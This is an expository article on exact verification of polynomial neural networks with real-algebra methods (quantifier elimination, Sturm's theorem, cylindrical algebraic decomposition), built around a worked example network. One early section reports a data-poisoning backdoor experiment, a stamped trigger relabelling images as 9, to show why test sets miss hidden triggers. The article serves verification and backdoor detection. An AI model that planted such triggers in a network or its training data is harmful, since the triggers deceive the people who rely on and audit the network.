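# Exact decision procedures from real algebra for polynomial neural networks

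## Polynomial networks and the statements one wants to decide about them

A polynomial neural network uses only additions and multiplications, whereas most networks also apply another function between layers, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A polynomial network's outputs are therefore polynomials in its inputs, so a claim about its behavior on a whole region of inputs is a claim about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. Algorithms from real algebra, the theory of such inequalities, can always determine whether such a claim is true or false without sampling inputs, but their running time grows steeply with the number of variables.

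### From layers to polynomials

A polynomial neural network usually alternates linear maps with an activation function that raises each entry of a vector to a fixed power. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) studies this construction in detail, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) also allows constant terms (biases). With biases, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and raises each entry to the d-th power. One more weight matrix and bias vector then produce the outputs. In a classifier, the outputs are scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers finish with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so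 one can drop it when the question concerns only the predicted class.

The d-th power of a polynomial of degree m has degree dm, so each hidden layer multiplies the degree by d. A network with s hidden layers is therefore a polynomial in its inputs of degree D = d^s, called the composite degree, although for special weights the top terms may cancel and lower the degree. With squared activations, three hidden layers give degree 8 and ten give degree 1,024.

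A bilinear layer applies two matrices W and V to its input x and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each entry of the product is a quadratic form, a polynomial whose terms all have degree two, and can be written as x^T M x, where M is a symmetric matrix (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*). Appending a constant 1 to the input accounts for biases. Choosing W = V gives squared activations. Conversely, the identity ab = ((a + b)^2 − (a − b)^2)/4 turns any bilinear layer into a squared layer of twice the width, so networks of the two types compute the same functions.

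Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers, which are polynomial, reach the same loss as models with the usual gated layers when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) also replaces attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between positions in a text, with a polynomial version of degree 5. Degrees multiply under composition, so adding a bilinear layer, which has degree 2, gives degree 10, and two such pairs give degree 100. Flexibility is part of the reason to accept a high degree. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) notes that polynomial networks with a fixed activation degree cannot approximate every continuous function, but can if the degree is allowed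 to vary.

### A network small enough to expand by hand

An example from Alexandr and colleagues has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units with squared activations, and two classes, c and c'. The hidden units are

h1 = (x1 + 2x2)^2 and h2 = (3x1 + x2 + 1)^2.

Class c receives the score 2h1 + h2 + 2, and class c' the score h1 + 2h2 + 1. Only the difference of the scores matters for the prediction. Call it B:

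B = h1 − h2 + 1

= (x1^2 + 4x1x2 + 4x2^2) − (9x1^2 + 6x1x2 + x2^2 + 6x1 + 2x2 + 1) + 1

= −8x1^2 − 2x1x2 + 3x2^2 − 6x1 − 2x2.

The network predicts c where B is positive and c' where B is negative. The two classes tie where B = 0, and these points form the decision boundary, which is a hyperbola here. At the test input (−2, 0), the hidden units take the values 4 and 25 and the scores are 35 and 55, so B = −20 and the network predicts c' by a wide margin.

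### Why a test set is not enough

Someone who has a network's weights but not its training data can make up inputs and run them, but this only yields facts about those inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. They trained a bilinear network on photographs of house-number digits, after stamping a small black diamond into a corner of 10% of the training images and relabelling those images as 9. The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as 9, and it still classified 81% of ordinary test images correctly. They found almost no difference between the network's behaviour on clean images before and after the tampering. The difference was plain on stamped images, but running that test requires knowing about the diamond.

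The weights determine the network's output on every input, with or without the trigger stamped on it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this to compute a similarity measure from the weights alone, and it did detect the tampering. However, the measure equals an average over normally distributed random inputs, and an average can hide a large difference on a small set of inputs. Ruling out a hidden trigger requires a statement that holds for every input.

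Other researchers have made the same demand. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that most work on neural network verification proves facts only about small neighbourhoods of known inputs, which leaves most of the input space uncovered. Similar concerns arise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, question methods that extract features from a network's activations on a dataset, because nobody knows how well the results hold on unfamiliar data. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers from their weights, but they had to understand how the models worked before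 they could devise the proof strategies. A decision procedure requires only the polynomial and a precise statement about it, so it can be applied without that understanding.

### Properties as first-order sentences

The precise statements are first-order sentences over the reals. They are built from polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "implies" and the quantifiers "for all real x" and "there is a real x". Every variable is bound by a quantifier, so each sentence is either true or false. In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) propose this logic as a language for querying networks and show that many notions from verification and explainable AI can be expressed in it. Four properties of the running example will serve as illustrations.

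Suppose one wants to know whether the network keeps class c' on the disc of radius r around (−2, 0). The sentence is

for all x1, x2: (x1 + 2)^2 + x2^2 ≤ r^2 implies B(x1, x2) < 0.

For r = 1 the sentence is true. Writing x1 = −2 + a and x2 = b gives B = 1 − (3 − 2a + b)(7 − 4a − 3b), because h1 − h2 is a difference of two squares. On the unit disc the first factor is at least 3 − √5, about 0.76, and the second is at least 2. Their product exceeds 1.5, so B stays below −0.5. For r = 3/2 the sentence is false, since the disc then contains the point (−1/2, 0), where B = 1. The proof for r = 1 uses a factorisation that most polynomials do not have, so a general algorithm has to work without one. With more than two classes, the part after "implies" becomes a list of inequalities, one for each rival class.

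A margin asks for more than the right class: the winning score must lead by some fixed amount. Let K be the box of points with −5/2 ≤ x1 ≤ −3/2 and −1/2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1/2. That class c' leads by at least 7 throughout K is the sentence

for all x1, x2: (x1, x2) in K implies B(x1, x2) ≤ −7,

where "in K" abbreviates four linear inequalities. It is true. The largest value of B on the box is −31/4, at the corner (−3/2, 1/2), so the same sentence with 8 in place of 7 is false.

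Monotonicity compares two inputs. A bank may want a credit score never to fall when income rises and nothing else changes. For B and the input x1 on the same box, the corresponding sentence is

for all x1, x1', x2: (x1, x2) in K and (x1', x2) in K and x1 ≤ x1' implies B(x1, x2) ≤ B(x1', x2).

*Vehicle* (2022), which describes a specification language for networks, gives monotonicity as an example of a property that the query language of an existing verifier, Marabou, could not express, because the network occurs in it twice. First-order logic allows this, though the second copy needs an extra variable. For a polynomial, one can often avoid this variable by using the derivative. B is non-decreasing in x1 on K exactly if −16x1 − 2x2 − 6 ≥ 0 everywhere on K. This sentence has two variables instead of three, and it is true because the left side is at least 17 on K. On the whole plane monotonicity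 fails, since B rises from −20 at (−2, 0) to 1 at (−1/2, 0) and falls to −14 at (1, 0).

The last of the four properties concerns two networks. Suppose an engineer prunes the example by deleting the weight from x2 to the second hidden unit, which becomes (3x1 + 1)^2, and let P be the new score difference. The statement that pruning changes the score difference by at most 7 on the box is

for all x1, x2: (x1, x2) in K implies −7 ≤ P(x1, x2) − B(x1, x2) ≤ 7.

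Here P − B = x2(6x1 + x2 + 2), whose absolute value on K is at most 27/4, so the sentence is true. Combined with the margin, this bound gives P ≤ −31/4 + 27/4 = −1 on K, so the pruned network still predicts c' on the entire box. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, says the reason to care about equivalence is to allow this kind of replacement of a large network by one that needs fewer resources. The restriction to a box is essential. A nonconstant polynomial is unbounded on the plane, so two polynomial networks that stay within some tolerance of each other on all inputs differ only by constants.

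Boetius and Leue observe that if a global statement requires any two inputs at distance at most δ to receive the same class, the network must give all inputs the same class, because a chain of short steps connects any input to any other. They instead bound how much the scores may change, or let the network flag inputs near its decision boundary.

All four example sentences are purely universal, meaning that every quantifier is a "for all" at the front, so their negations are existential. A counterexample to the claim about the disc is a pair of real numbers with (x1 + 2)^2 + x2^2 ≤ r^2 and B ≥ 0. A counterexample to monotonicity consists of two inputs that differ only in x1. Deciding a universal claim therefore amounts to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem known as the existential theory of the reals. It is easy to check a given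 counterexample but hard to prove that none exists.

Other properties mix the quantifiers. Someone whom the network has put in class c' may ask how far their data would have to change for the answer to be c. The sentence

for all x in K there is a y such that |x − y|^2 ≤ 4 and B(y) > 0

means that from every point of the box a change of length at most 2 is enough. (Here x and y each stand for a pair of real numbers.) The sentence is true. Given x = (x1, x2), take y = (−1/2, x2), which lies at most 2 away. There B equals 3x2^2 − x2 + 1, which is positive for every x2. The choice of y depends on x, and this makes the sentence harder than a universal one. To refute it, one would need a point x together with a proof that B ≤ 0 on the whole disc of radius 2 around x, so a single point no longer settles the matter. Grohe and colleagues treat a close relative, the search for the nearest input with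 a desired outcome, with a refused loan as their example. Bollig gives a more mathematical case, that every possible pair of outputs arises from some input. This fails for the running example, because the score of class c never falls below 2.

Polynomials matter here because the logic's only operations are addition and multiplication. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every sentence in this logic. Bollig shows that if the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are allowed as activation functions, alongside the ReLU and a logarithmic variant of it, the problem becomes equivalent to deciding the first-order theory of the reals with the exponential function. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide that theory.

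### Sets, numbers and costs

A semialgebraic set is a set of real points defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The disc, the box, the region where the example network predicts c, and the decision boundary are all semialgebraic. On a line, every semialgebraic set is a finite union of points and intervals. For instance, along the line x2 = 0, B equals −2x1(4x1 + 3), and the network predicts c exactly on the interval from −3/4 to 0.

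The endpoints can be irrational. Along the line x1 = −2, the boundary condition is 3t^2 + 2t − 20 = 0, where t stands for x2, and its positive solution is (√61 − 1)/3, roughly 2.27. This number is algebraic, meaning it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. A computer can store it exactly as the polynomial 3t^2 + 2t − 20 and the interval from 2 to 3, which contains only one of the polynomial's roots.

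The input is also exact. A computer stores a weight as a floating-point number, which is an integer times a power of two and therefore a fraction. In double precision, for example, 0.1 is stored as exactly 3602879701896397/2^55. Multiplying an inequality by a common denominator leaves integer coefficients, so whether a sentence is true of a given network is a well-posed question about integers. The answer applies to the network as a real-valued function, but a deployed network rounds as it computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the consequences of this difference.

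An algorithm's running time is singly exponential in the number of variables n if it grows like c^n for some constant c, and doubly exponential if it grows like c^(c^n). With c = 2, these come to 32 and about 4.3 billion for five variables, and to 1,024 and a 309-digit number for ten. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014), a survey, relates the two rates to how algorithms remove variables. Algorithms based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which cuts space into cells, are doubly exponential and remove one variable at a time, whereas the singly exponential ones remove a whole block of variables under the same quantifier in one step.

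Grohe and colleagues stress that the running time is exponential mainly in the number of variables and quantifiers. If the question stays fixed and a quantifier-free formula describes the network, the time grows only polynomially with the length of that formula. This gives some hope for networks with few inputs, even deep ones. Ten squared layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024, which in two variables has at most 525,825 coefficients, few enough to store in a computer's memory. A network with just two squared layers that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels has degree 4 and 784 inputs, and its polynomial can have about 16 billion coefficients. But deciding a sentence about a polynomial is much harder than writing the polynomial down, and depth raises the degree that every algorithm has to handle, so a small number of inputs may not be enough to make an exact answer practical.

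## Eliminating a quantifier: the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem

A computer cannot try every real number, so an algorithm that decides sentences about all inputs has to eliminate the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". For example, if a ≠ 0, the condition "there is a real t with at^2 + bt + c = 0" is equivalent to b^2 − 4ac ≥ 0, which has no quantifier. Quantifier elimination means replacing a formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. Alfred Tarski proved that this is possible for every first-order formula over the reals, and Abraham Seidenberg later found the result independently.

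### Formulas and shadows

A free variable in a formula is one that no quantifier binds. "There is an x2 with B(x1, x2) = 0" has the free variable x1, so it is true for some values of x1 and false for others. The logical form of the theorem, given in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*, is that every first-order formula over the reals has a quantifier-free equivalent that is true for exactly the same values of the free variables. The geometric form, given in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025), is that every projection of a semialgebraic set is semialgebraic. A projection drops some of the coordinates of each point in the set.

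These are the same theorem, because a number x1 lies in the shadow of a plane set exactly if there is an x2 for which (x1, x2) lies in the set. Taking a shadow therefore removes a "there is". "For all x2" means that no x2 is an exception, so removing it takes a complement, a shadow and another complement. Inequalities are essential because the shadow of the circle x1^2 + x2^2 = 1 on the x1-axis is the interval from −1 to 1, which no polynomial equation in x1 defines.

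To decide a sentence, one eliminates its quantifiers from the inside out. A sentence has no free variables, so at the end only comparisons between specific numbers remain, such as −3 < 0, and a computer can check those. In *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, Collins credits this observation to Tarski.

Tarski's theorem also implies that if some real input violates a property of a network, some input with algebraic coordinates violates it too, and a computer can store that input exactly. The real numbers and the real algebraic numbers are both real closed fields, which are ordered number systems where every positive element has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The implication follows because, as *The Fundamental Theorem of Algebra made effective* (2008) explains, all real closed fields satisfy the same first-order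 sentences.

### Sturm's theorem and networks with one input

*An Introduction to Semialgebraic Geometry* (Coste, 2002) starts with the problem of counting the real roots of a polynomial in one variable, which Sturm solved in 1835. For a polynomial p, Sturm's method builds a list that begins with p and its derivative p'. Each later entry is the remainder from dividing the entry two places before it by the entry just before it, with the sign reversed. The list ends when a remainder is zero. For any real number a, let V(a) be the number of sign changes in the list's values at a, ignoring zeros. If a < b and neither is a root of p, then p has V(a) − V(b) distinct real roots between a and b.

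To prove this, we track V(a) as a increases. The signs of p and p' differ just before a simple root of p and agree just after it, so V drops by one. At a root of a later polynomial in the list, the polynomials before and after it are negatives of each other, so they have opposite signs. These three polynomials therefore contribute exactly one sign change near the root, whatever the sign of the middle one, and V is unaffected. If p has a repeated root, the same argument works after dividing every polynomial in the list by the last one.

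Consider a network with one input x, a first-layer hidden unit x^2 and a second-layer hidden unit (x^2 − 2)^2. Let the score difference between two classes be p = (x^2 − 2)^2 − 2 = x^4 − 4x^2 + 2. Multiplying a member of the list by a positive constant does not change its signs, so the list simplifies to x^4 − 4x^2 + 2, x^3 − 2x, x^2 − 1, x, 1. The signs of its members are as follows.

| Input | x^4 − 4x^2 + 2 | x^3 − 2x | x^2 − 1 | x | 1 | Sign changes |
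|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far to the left | + | − | + | − | + | 4 |
| −1/2 | + | + | − | − | + | 2 |
| 1/2 | + | − | − | + | + | 2 |
| far to the right | + | + | + | + | + | 0 |

The network therefore has four decision boundary points, and none lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Since p(0) = 2, the network predicts the same class on that entire interval.

To find the predicted class everywhere on the line, one can halve intervals until each contains at most one root, then evaluate p once between neighbouring roots. In the example, the class changes at about ±0.765 and ±1.848. With more than two classes, one does this for the score difference of each pair. Sturm's method can also check monotonicity through the sign of p'. For a polynomial of degree D, Sturm's list has at most D + 1 members. Ten squared layers give a degree of at most 1,024, and so at most 1,025 polynomials, although their coefficients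 can become long.

Procedures based on Sturm's theorem alone can generally handle only formulas with a single polynomial, as *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (2015) notes. To handle several, the Sturm–Tarski theorem starts the list with p and p'q instead of p and p'. The difference in sign changes is then the number of roots of p at which q is positive minus the number at which q is negative.

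For instance, on the line x1 = −2, the running example's boundary condition is p = 3t^2 + 2t − 20 = 0, where t stands for x2. To find the signs of the roots, let q = t. The list is then 3t^2 + 2t − 20, 6t^2 + 2t, 20 − t, −2440, which has one sign change at each end of the line. Because these counts are equal, p has as many positive roots as negative ones. Sturm's theorem gives two roots in total, and 0 is not a root, so one is positive and one is negative. Repeating the count with q^2 in place of q separates out any roots at which q is zero, and using products of several polynomials in place of q gives the counts for combinations of conditions.

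A formula that contains only strict inequalities has no equation whose roots we can test. Let Q be the product of the polynomials in the inequalities. A solution interval either extends to infinity or has roots of Q at both ends, in which case Q' has a root inside it. It is therefore enough to check the signs of the polynomials at the roots of Q' and far to the left and right.

### Other variables as parameters

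With more inputs, the algorithm eliminates one variable at a time. To eliminate x2, for example, it treats the polynomials as polynomials in x2 whose coefficients are polynomials in the remaining variables. Division works as before, except that the degree depends on whether the leading coefficient is zero, so the algorithm branches on the two cases. Where the coefficient is nonzero, the algorithm avoids fractions by multiplying by an even power of it, which is positive and so changes no sign. Each branch ends with a finite list of polynomials, and the signs of their leading coefficients determine the number of roots. "There is an x2" thus becomes a finite combination of conditions on polynomials without x2.

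For the running example, write B as a polynomial in x2:

B = 3x2^2 − (2x1 + 2)x2 − (8x1^2 + 6x1).

The leading coefficient is 3, so no branching is necessary at the start. The derivative is 6x2 − 2x1 − 2, and dividing B by it leaves the remainder −(25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1)/3. With its sign reversed, this is the last member of the list. Let s be the sign of 25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1. For very negative x2 the signs in the list are +, −, s, and for very positive x2 they are +, +, s. If s is positive, the number of changes drops from two to zero, so B has two roots. If s is zero, it drops from one to zero, so there is one root. If s is negative, there is one change at both ends and no root. Therefore

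there is an x2 with B(x1, x2) = 0

is equivalent to

25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1 ≥ 0.

The inequality fails only between (−2 − √3)/5 and (−2 + √3)/5, or about −0.746 and −0.054. This interval is a gap in the projection of the decision boundary onto the x1-axis. For x1 in the gap, B is positive for every x2, so the network always predicts c. Over the complex numbers there would be no gap, because every quadratic equation has a complex solution.

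A further elimination decides whether a sentence is true. One such sentence claims that for every x1 there is an x2 at which the two classes tie. Eliminating x2 turns this into "for all x1, 25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1 ≥ 0". A counterexample would satisfy 25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1 < 0, so one checks the root of the derivative, x1 = −2/5. The polynomial is −3 there, so the claim is false.

### Exact sets of inputs and weights

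Elimination with a free variable gives the exact set of values for which a property holds, whereas a test or a proof about one network gives a yes or no answer. The free variable can be an input, as x1 was above, or part of the specification. For example, if we leave the radius r free in the formula stating that the network assigns class c' to every point of a disc around the test input (−2, 0), elimination gives a condition on r alone. Its nonnegative solutions run from 0 up to, but not including, the robustness radius, which is the distance from the test input to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

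Weights can be free as well. In the running example, replace the weight 1 from x2 to the second hidden unit by w, which makes this unit (3x1 + wx2 + 1)^2. For which w does the network predict c at x1 = −1/2 whatever x2 is? With t for x2, the score difference there is

(2t − 1/2)^2 − (wt − 1/2)^2 + 1 = (4 − w^2)t^2 + (w − 2)t + 1,

and the question is when this is positive for all t. The leading coefficient now depends on w, so the algorithm has to branch:

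- If 4 − w^2 > 0, the expression is positive for all t exactly if (w − 2)^2 − 4(4 − w^2) < 0. This simplifies to (5w + 6)(w − 2) < 0, or −6/5 < w < 2.
- If 4 − w^2 < 0, the expression is negative for large t, so no such w works.
- If w = −2, the expression is 1 − 4t, which is negative for t = 1. If w = 2, it is the constant 1, which is positive.

The answer is −6/5 < w ≤ 2. This range includes both the original weight, 1, and its pruned value, 0. An engineer could therefore set the weight to any value in the range and keep this property. The endpoint w = 2 is included only because the top term vanishes there, so a calculation that ignored this case would miss it.

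In *On the space of coefficients of a Feed Forward Neural Network*, Valluri and Campbell (2021) apply the same idea to networks with piecewise linear activations. They fix an architecture and a function, let all weights, biases and thresholds vary, and show that the parameter values that produce the function form a semialgebraic set. In one small example, they determine for which c and d every point (x, y) of the plane satisfies x + y ≥ c or x + y ≤ d. Eliminating x and y leaves the condition d ≥ c.

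One can also eliminate the weights, which leaves conditions on the coefficients of the function. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) points out that, with a polynomial activation, the functions an architecture can compute form a semialgebraic set. For example, a single unit (ax1 + bx2)^2 computes px1^2 + qx1x2 + rx2^2, where p = a^2, q = 2ab and r = b^2. Eliminating a and b gives q^2 = 4pr, p ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0, so one can tell from the coefficients alone whether such a unit can compute a given polynomial.

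### Where the exponential function enters

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the hyperbolic tangent both contain the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to write questions about sigmoid networks as first-order formulas that include the exponential. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide all such sentences, a question called Tarski's exponential function problem.

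Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recall in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* that quantifier elimination fails once the exponential function is available. Alex Wilkie proved the weaker result that every formula is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are a block of "there is" at the front. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie then showed that a decision algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. According to this conjecture, if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are n that together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with integer coefficients. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still treat it as an unproved assumption in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

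The conjecture matters because a decision procedure must recognise when a number is exactly zero. Computing enough digits of an expression in e and e^e will eventually show that it is nonzero, if it is, but no number of digits can prove that it equals zero. Schanuel's conjecture implies that e and e^e satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation, which would settle such cases. *Characterizing decidability in a quasianalytic setting* (2010) recounts the argument that even sentences without quantifiers raise hard open questions like this. Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of the conditional result, using an explicit list of axioms. If the conjecture is true, these axioms prove or refute every sentence, so a computer could search through all proofs until it found the answer. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture.

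Exponentials of exponentials arise when one sigmoid layer feeds another. With a single hidden layer, the inputs occur inside only one level of exponentials, and Ivanov and colleagues used this to avoid the conjecture. They replaced the exponentials of suitably scaled inputs with new variables, which turns the question into one about polynomials. Their theorem requires the exponential of every hidden-layer bias to be rational, with a similar condition on the bounds of the input intervals. Since e raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational, a network with floating-point biases satisfies these assumptions only if all its hidden-layer biases are zero, although Ivanov and colleagues call the assumptions mild.

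Quantifier elimination can remove this restriction. If the weights, biases and bounds are rational, every constant that the substitution introduces is a power of a single number c = e^(1/q), for some whole number q. We can treat c as a free variable and eliminate all the others, which leaves only the signs of integer polynomials at c to determine. Since c is transcendental, any of these polynomials that is not identically zero is nonzero at c, so computing c to enough digits determines its sign.

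For deeper networks, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved the equivalence mentioned earlier between Tarski's problem and the verification of networks that may also use the logarithmic activation ln(max(t, 0) + 1). One direction follows from rewriting the activations using the exponential function. For example, y is the sigmoid of x exactly if (e^x + 1)y = e^x. For the other direction, they combined the inverses of the sigmoid and tanh with the logarithmic activation to obtain the ordinary logarithm, which converts multiplication into addition. Because this step needs the unusual logarithmic activation, the theorem leaves open whether networks with only sigmoid and tanh units are as hard to verify. An algorithm for verifying them might exist even if Tarski's problem had a negative answer.

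*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports results by Wurm that exact verification with any nonlinear polynomial activation is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals, which is difficult but decidable. The same work shows that for activations such as the sigmoid, a robust version of verification that tolerates small errors is NP-complete and hence also decidable. The open question about sigmoid networks therefore concerns exact verification.

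### Why Tarski's procedure was unusable

Tarski found his method in 1930. According to the description of the University of California Press edition of *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a Paris publisher planned to bring it out in 1939, but the war prevented this, and the RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948 with a decision-making machine in mind. Programmers implemented the algorithm on computers in the 1950s, but it was too slow to produce interesting results.

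The running example has too low a degree and too few variables to show the problem. Even with two variables, degrees grow quickly with depth. For a general polynomial of degree D in two variables, the condition for a repeated root in x2 is a polynomial in x1 of degree D(D − 1). This degree is 2 for the running example, 12 for two squared layers and 1,047,552 for ten. Tarski's method also branches on the coefficients of many intermediate remainders, and each elimination starts from the larger collection of polynomials that the previous one produced.

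*Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* explains that the complexity of Tarski's algorithm exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of three 2s, 2^(2^2), is 16. A tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. A doubly exponential bound, by contrast, has a fixed height however many variables there are. *Formal proofs in real algebraic geometry* (2012) describes a simpler elimination algorithm with the same defect. Its complexity is a tower of exponentials in the number of quantifiers.

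According to *Elementary recursive quantifier elimination based on Thom encoding and sign determination* (2016), the early proofs by Tarski, Seidenberg, Cohen and Hörmander all gave algorithms whose running time is not bounded by any tower of exponentials of fixed height, but Leonard Monk later found a decision algorithm that has such a bound. Doubly exponential growth is unavoidable for quantifier elimination in general, and Collins achieved this bound by replacing Tarski's branching remainder sequences with a division of space into cells.

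## Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Collins's method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), divides space into finitely many connected cells so that each given polynomial is positive, negative or zero throughout each cell. Evaluating the polynomials at one sample point per cell therefore gives their signs everywhere. *A short history of quantifier elimination methods* dates the discovery to 1973, and Collins published it in 1975. The decomposition is called cylindrical because the projections of any two cells onto the first *k* coordinates are either identical or disjoint, for every *k*. The cells are therefore stacked above the cells of a lower-dimensional decomposition, so quantifiers can be handled one variable at a time.

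### Projection, root isolation and lifting

Lee, del Río and Rahkooy (2025), in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2*, describe the algorithm as two phases that meet on the line. The first phase, projection, removes the last variable. It treats each polynomial as a polynomial in that variable, with coefficients that depend on the others, and computes expressions in the remaining variables:

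- the leading coefficients
- the discriminants, which vanish where a polynomial has a repeated root
- the resultants, which vanish where two polynomials share a root.

Repeated and shared roots may be complex. The algorithm then projects the new polynomials in the same way, until only x1 is left.

The algorithm isolates the real roots on the x1-line, for example with Sturm's theorem. These roots and the open intervals on either side of them are the first cells. The second phase is lifting. In each cell, the algorithm picks a sample point, substitutes it into the polynomials that also contain x2, and isolates their roots. Each root marks a curve above the cell, and each gap between roots marks a region. The algorithm then repeats this step for x3 and each remaining variable.

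In the running example, the leading coefficient of B in x2 is the constant 3, and there is no second polynomial to form a resultant with, so only the discriminant remains. It is 4(25x1^2 + 20x1 + 1), four times the polynomial that Sturm's method produced earlier. Its roots, (−2 ± √3)/5, divide the x1-line into five cells.

| Cell on the x1-line | Sample x1 | Roots of B in x2 | Cells in the stack | Signs of B, bottom to top |
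|---|---|---|---|---|
| left of −0.746 | −3/4 | 0 and 1/6 | 5 | + 0 − 0 + |
| the root near −0.746 | (−2 − √3)/5 | (3 − √3)/15 | 3 | + 0 + |
| between the roots | −2/5 | none | 1 | + |
| the root near −0.054 | (−2 + √3)/5 | (3 + √3)/15 | 3 | + 0 + |
| right of −0.054 | 0 | 0 and 2/3 | 5 | + 0 − 0 + |

The plane thus has 17 cells. The network predicts c on nine of them and c' on two, and the classes tie on the other six.

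Two of the sample values of x1 are irrational, and exact arithmetic with such numbers is slow. Lee and colleagues' program avoids this arithmetic by keeping only the cells of full dimension, of which this example has seven. These cells are enough for systems of strict inequalities, because their solution sets are open and so always meet a full-dimensional cell. Lee and colleagues' opening example asks for an x with 3 − x^2 > 0 and (7x − 12)(x^2 + x + 1) > 0. The solutions lie between 12/7 and √3, an interval less than 0.02 wide. The program finds a solution, while none of 1,001 evenly spaced test points between −50 and 50 lies in the interval.

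### From cells to truth values

Once the cells are known, each quantifier can be decided by checking finitely many of them. "There is an x2" means that at least one cell in a stack satisfies the condition, and "for all x2" means that every cell does. The same applies to x1 and the cells on the line.

For example, B has no zero in the middle stack, which again refutes the claim that for every x1 there is an x2 at which the classes tie. If x1 is free, the formula "there is an x2 with B = 0" holds on the other four cells of the line, whose union is the set that Sturm's method gave.

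### Delineability

All of this assumes that what happens above a sample point also happens above the rest of its cell. Delineability justifies this assumption. *Projective Delineability for Single Cell Construction* (Nalbach, Michel and colleagues, 2025) defines a polynomial as delineable over a cell R if its real roots above R form the graphs of continuous functions θ1 < … < θk on R, and each root has the same multiplicity everywhere on R.

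A single sample point cannot represent the whole interval −1 < x1 < 0, because B has no root in x2 at x1 = −2/5 but two at x1 = −3/4. The two roots merge and disappear near x1 = −0.746, where the discriminant is zero. A root can also go to infinity where the leading coefficient vanishes. For example, x1x2 − 1 has leading coefficient x1, and its root x2 = 1/x1 grows without bound as x1 approaches 0. With several polynomials, a root of one may cross a root of another, and their resultant is zero there. The zeros of the projection polynomials therefore mark every place where the pattern of roots can change.

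The precise theorem, which Nalbach and colleagues take from McCallum, has three conditions. The polynomial must not vanish identically above any point of R, its leading coefficient must have constant sign on R, and its discriminant must have constant order on R. The order of a polynomial at a point is the smallest number of differentiations that gives a nonzero partial derivative there. Constant sign is a weaker condition than constant order. For instance, x1x2 is zero everywhere on the line x1 = 0, but its order is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere on the line.

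### Adding the disc

To decide whether the network keeps class c' on the unit disc around (−2, 0), add the polynomial

C = (x1 + 2)^2 + x2^2 − 1.

It contributes two new non-constant projection polynomials. One is its own discriminant, −4(x1 + 1)(x1 + 3), which vanishes at the left and right ends of the disc. The other is the resultant of B and C:

125x1^4 + 420x1^3 + 570x1^2 + 364x1 + 93.

This quartic is positive for every real x1, so the circle and the decision boundary do not meet. The x1-line now has four cuts, at −3, −1 and the two earlier roots. These divide it into nine cells, whose stacks contain 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5 cells, 45 in all. Five of these 45 cells make up the disc and can be sampled at (−3, 0), (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (−2, 1) and (−1, 0). At these points B equals −54, −19, −20, −15 and −2, all negative, so the claim is true. This time the proof needs no factorisation.

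With radius 3/2, the resultant is, up to a constant factor,

2000x1^4 + 6720x1^3 + 7720x1^2 + 3504x1 + 553.

It has two real roots, near −1.34 and −1.20, where the circle crosses the decision boundary. The decomposition grows to 77 cells, one of which is the point (−1/2, 0), the counterexample given earlier for the larger disc.

### Why the cost is doubly exponential

One projection of m polynomials produces up to m leading coefficients, m discriminants and m(m − 1)/2 resultants. If the original polynomials have degree at most D, the new ones have degree at most D^2. Each projection therefore roughly squares both the number of polynomials and their degree, as Davenport stresses in *Why is quantifier elimination doubly exponential?* For two quadratic polynomials in five variables, such as a score difference and the polynomial defining a ball, these rules give the following upper limits.

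| Variables left | Polynomials | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 230 | 256 |
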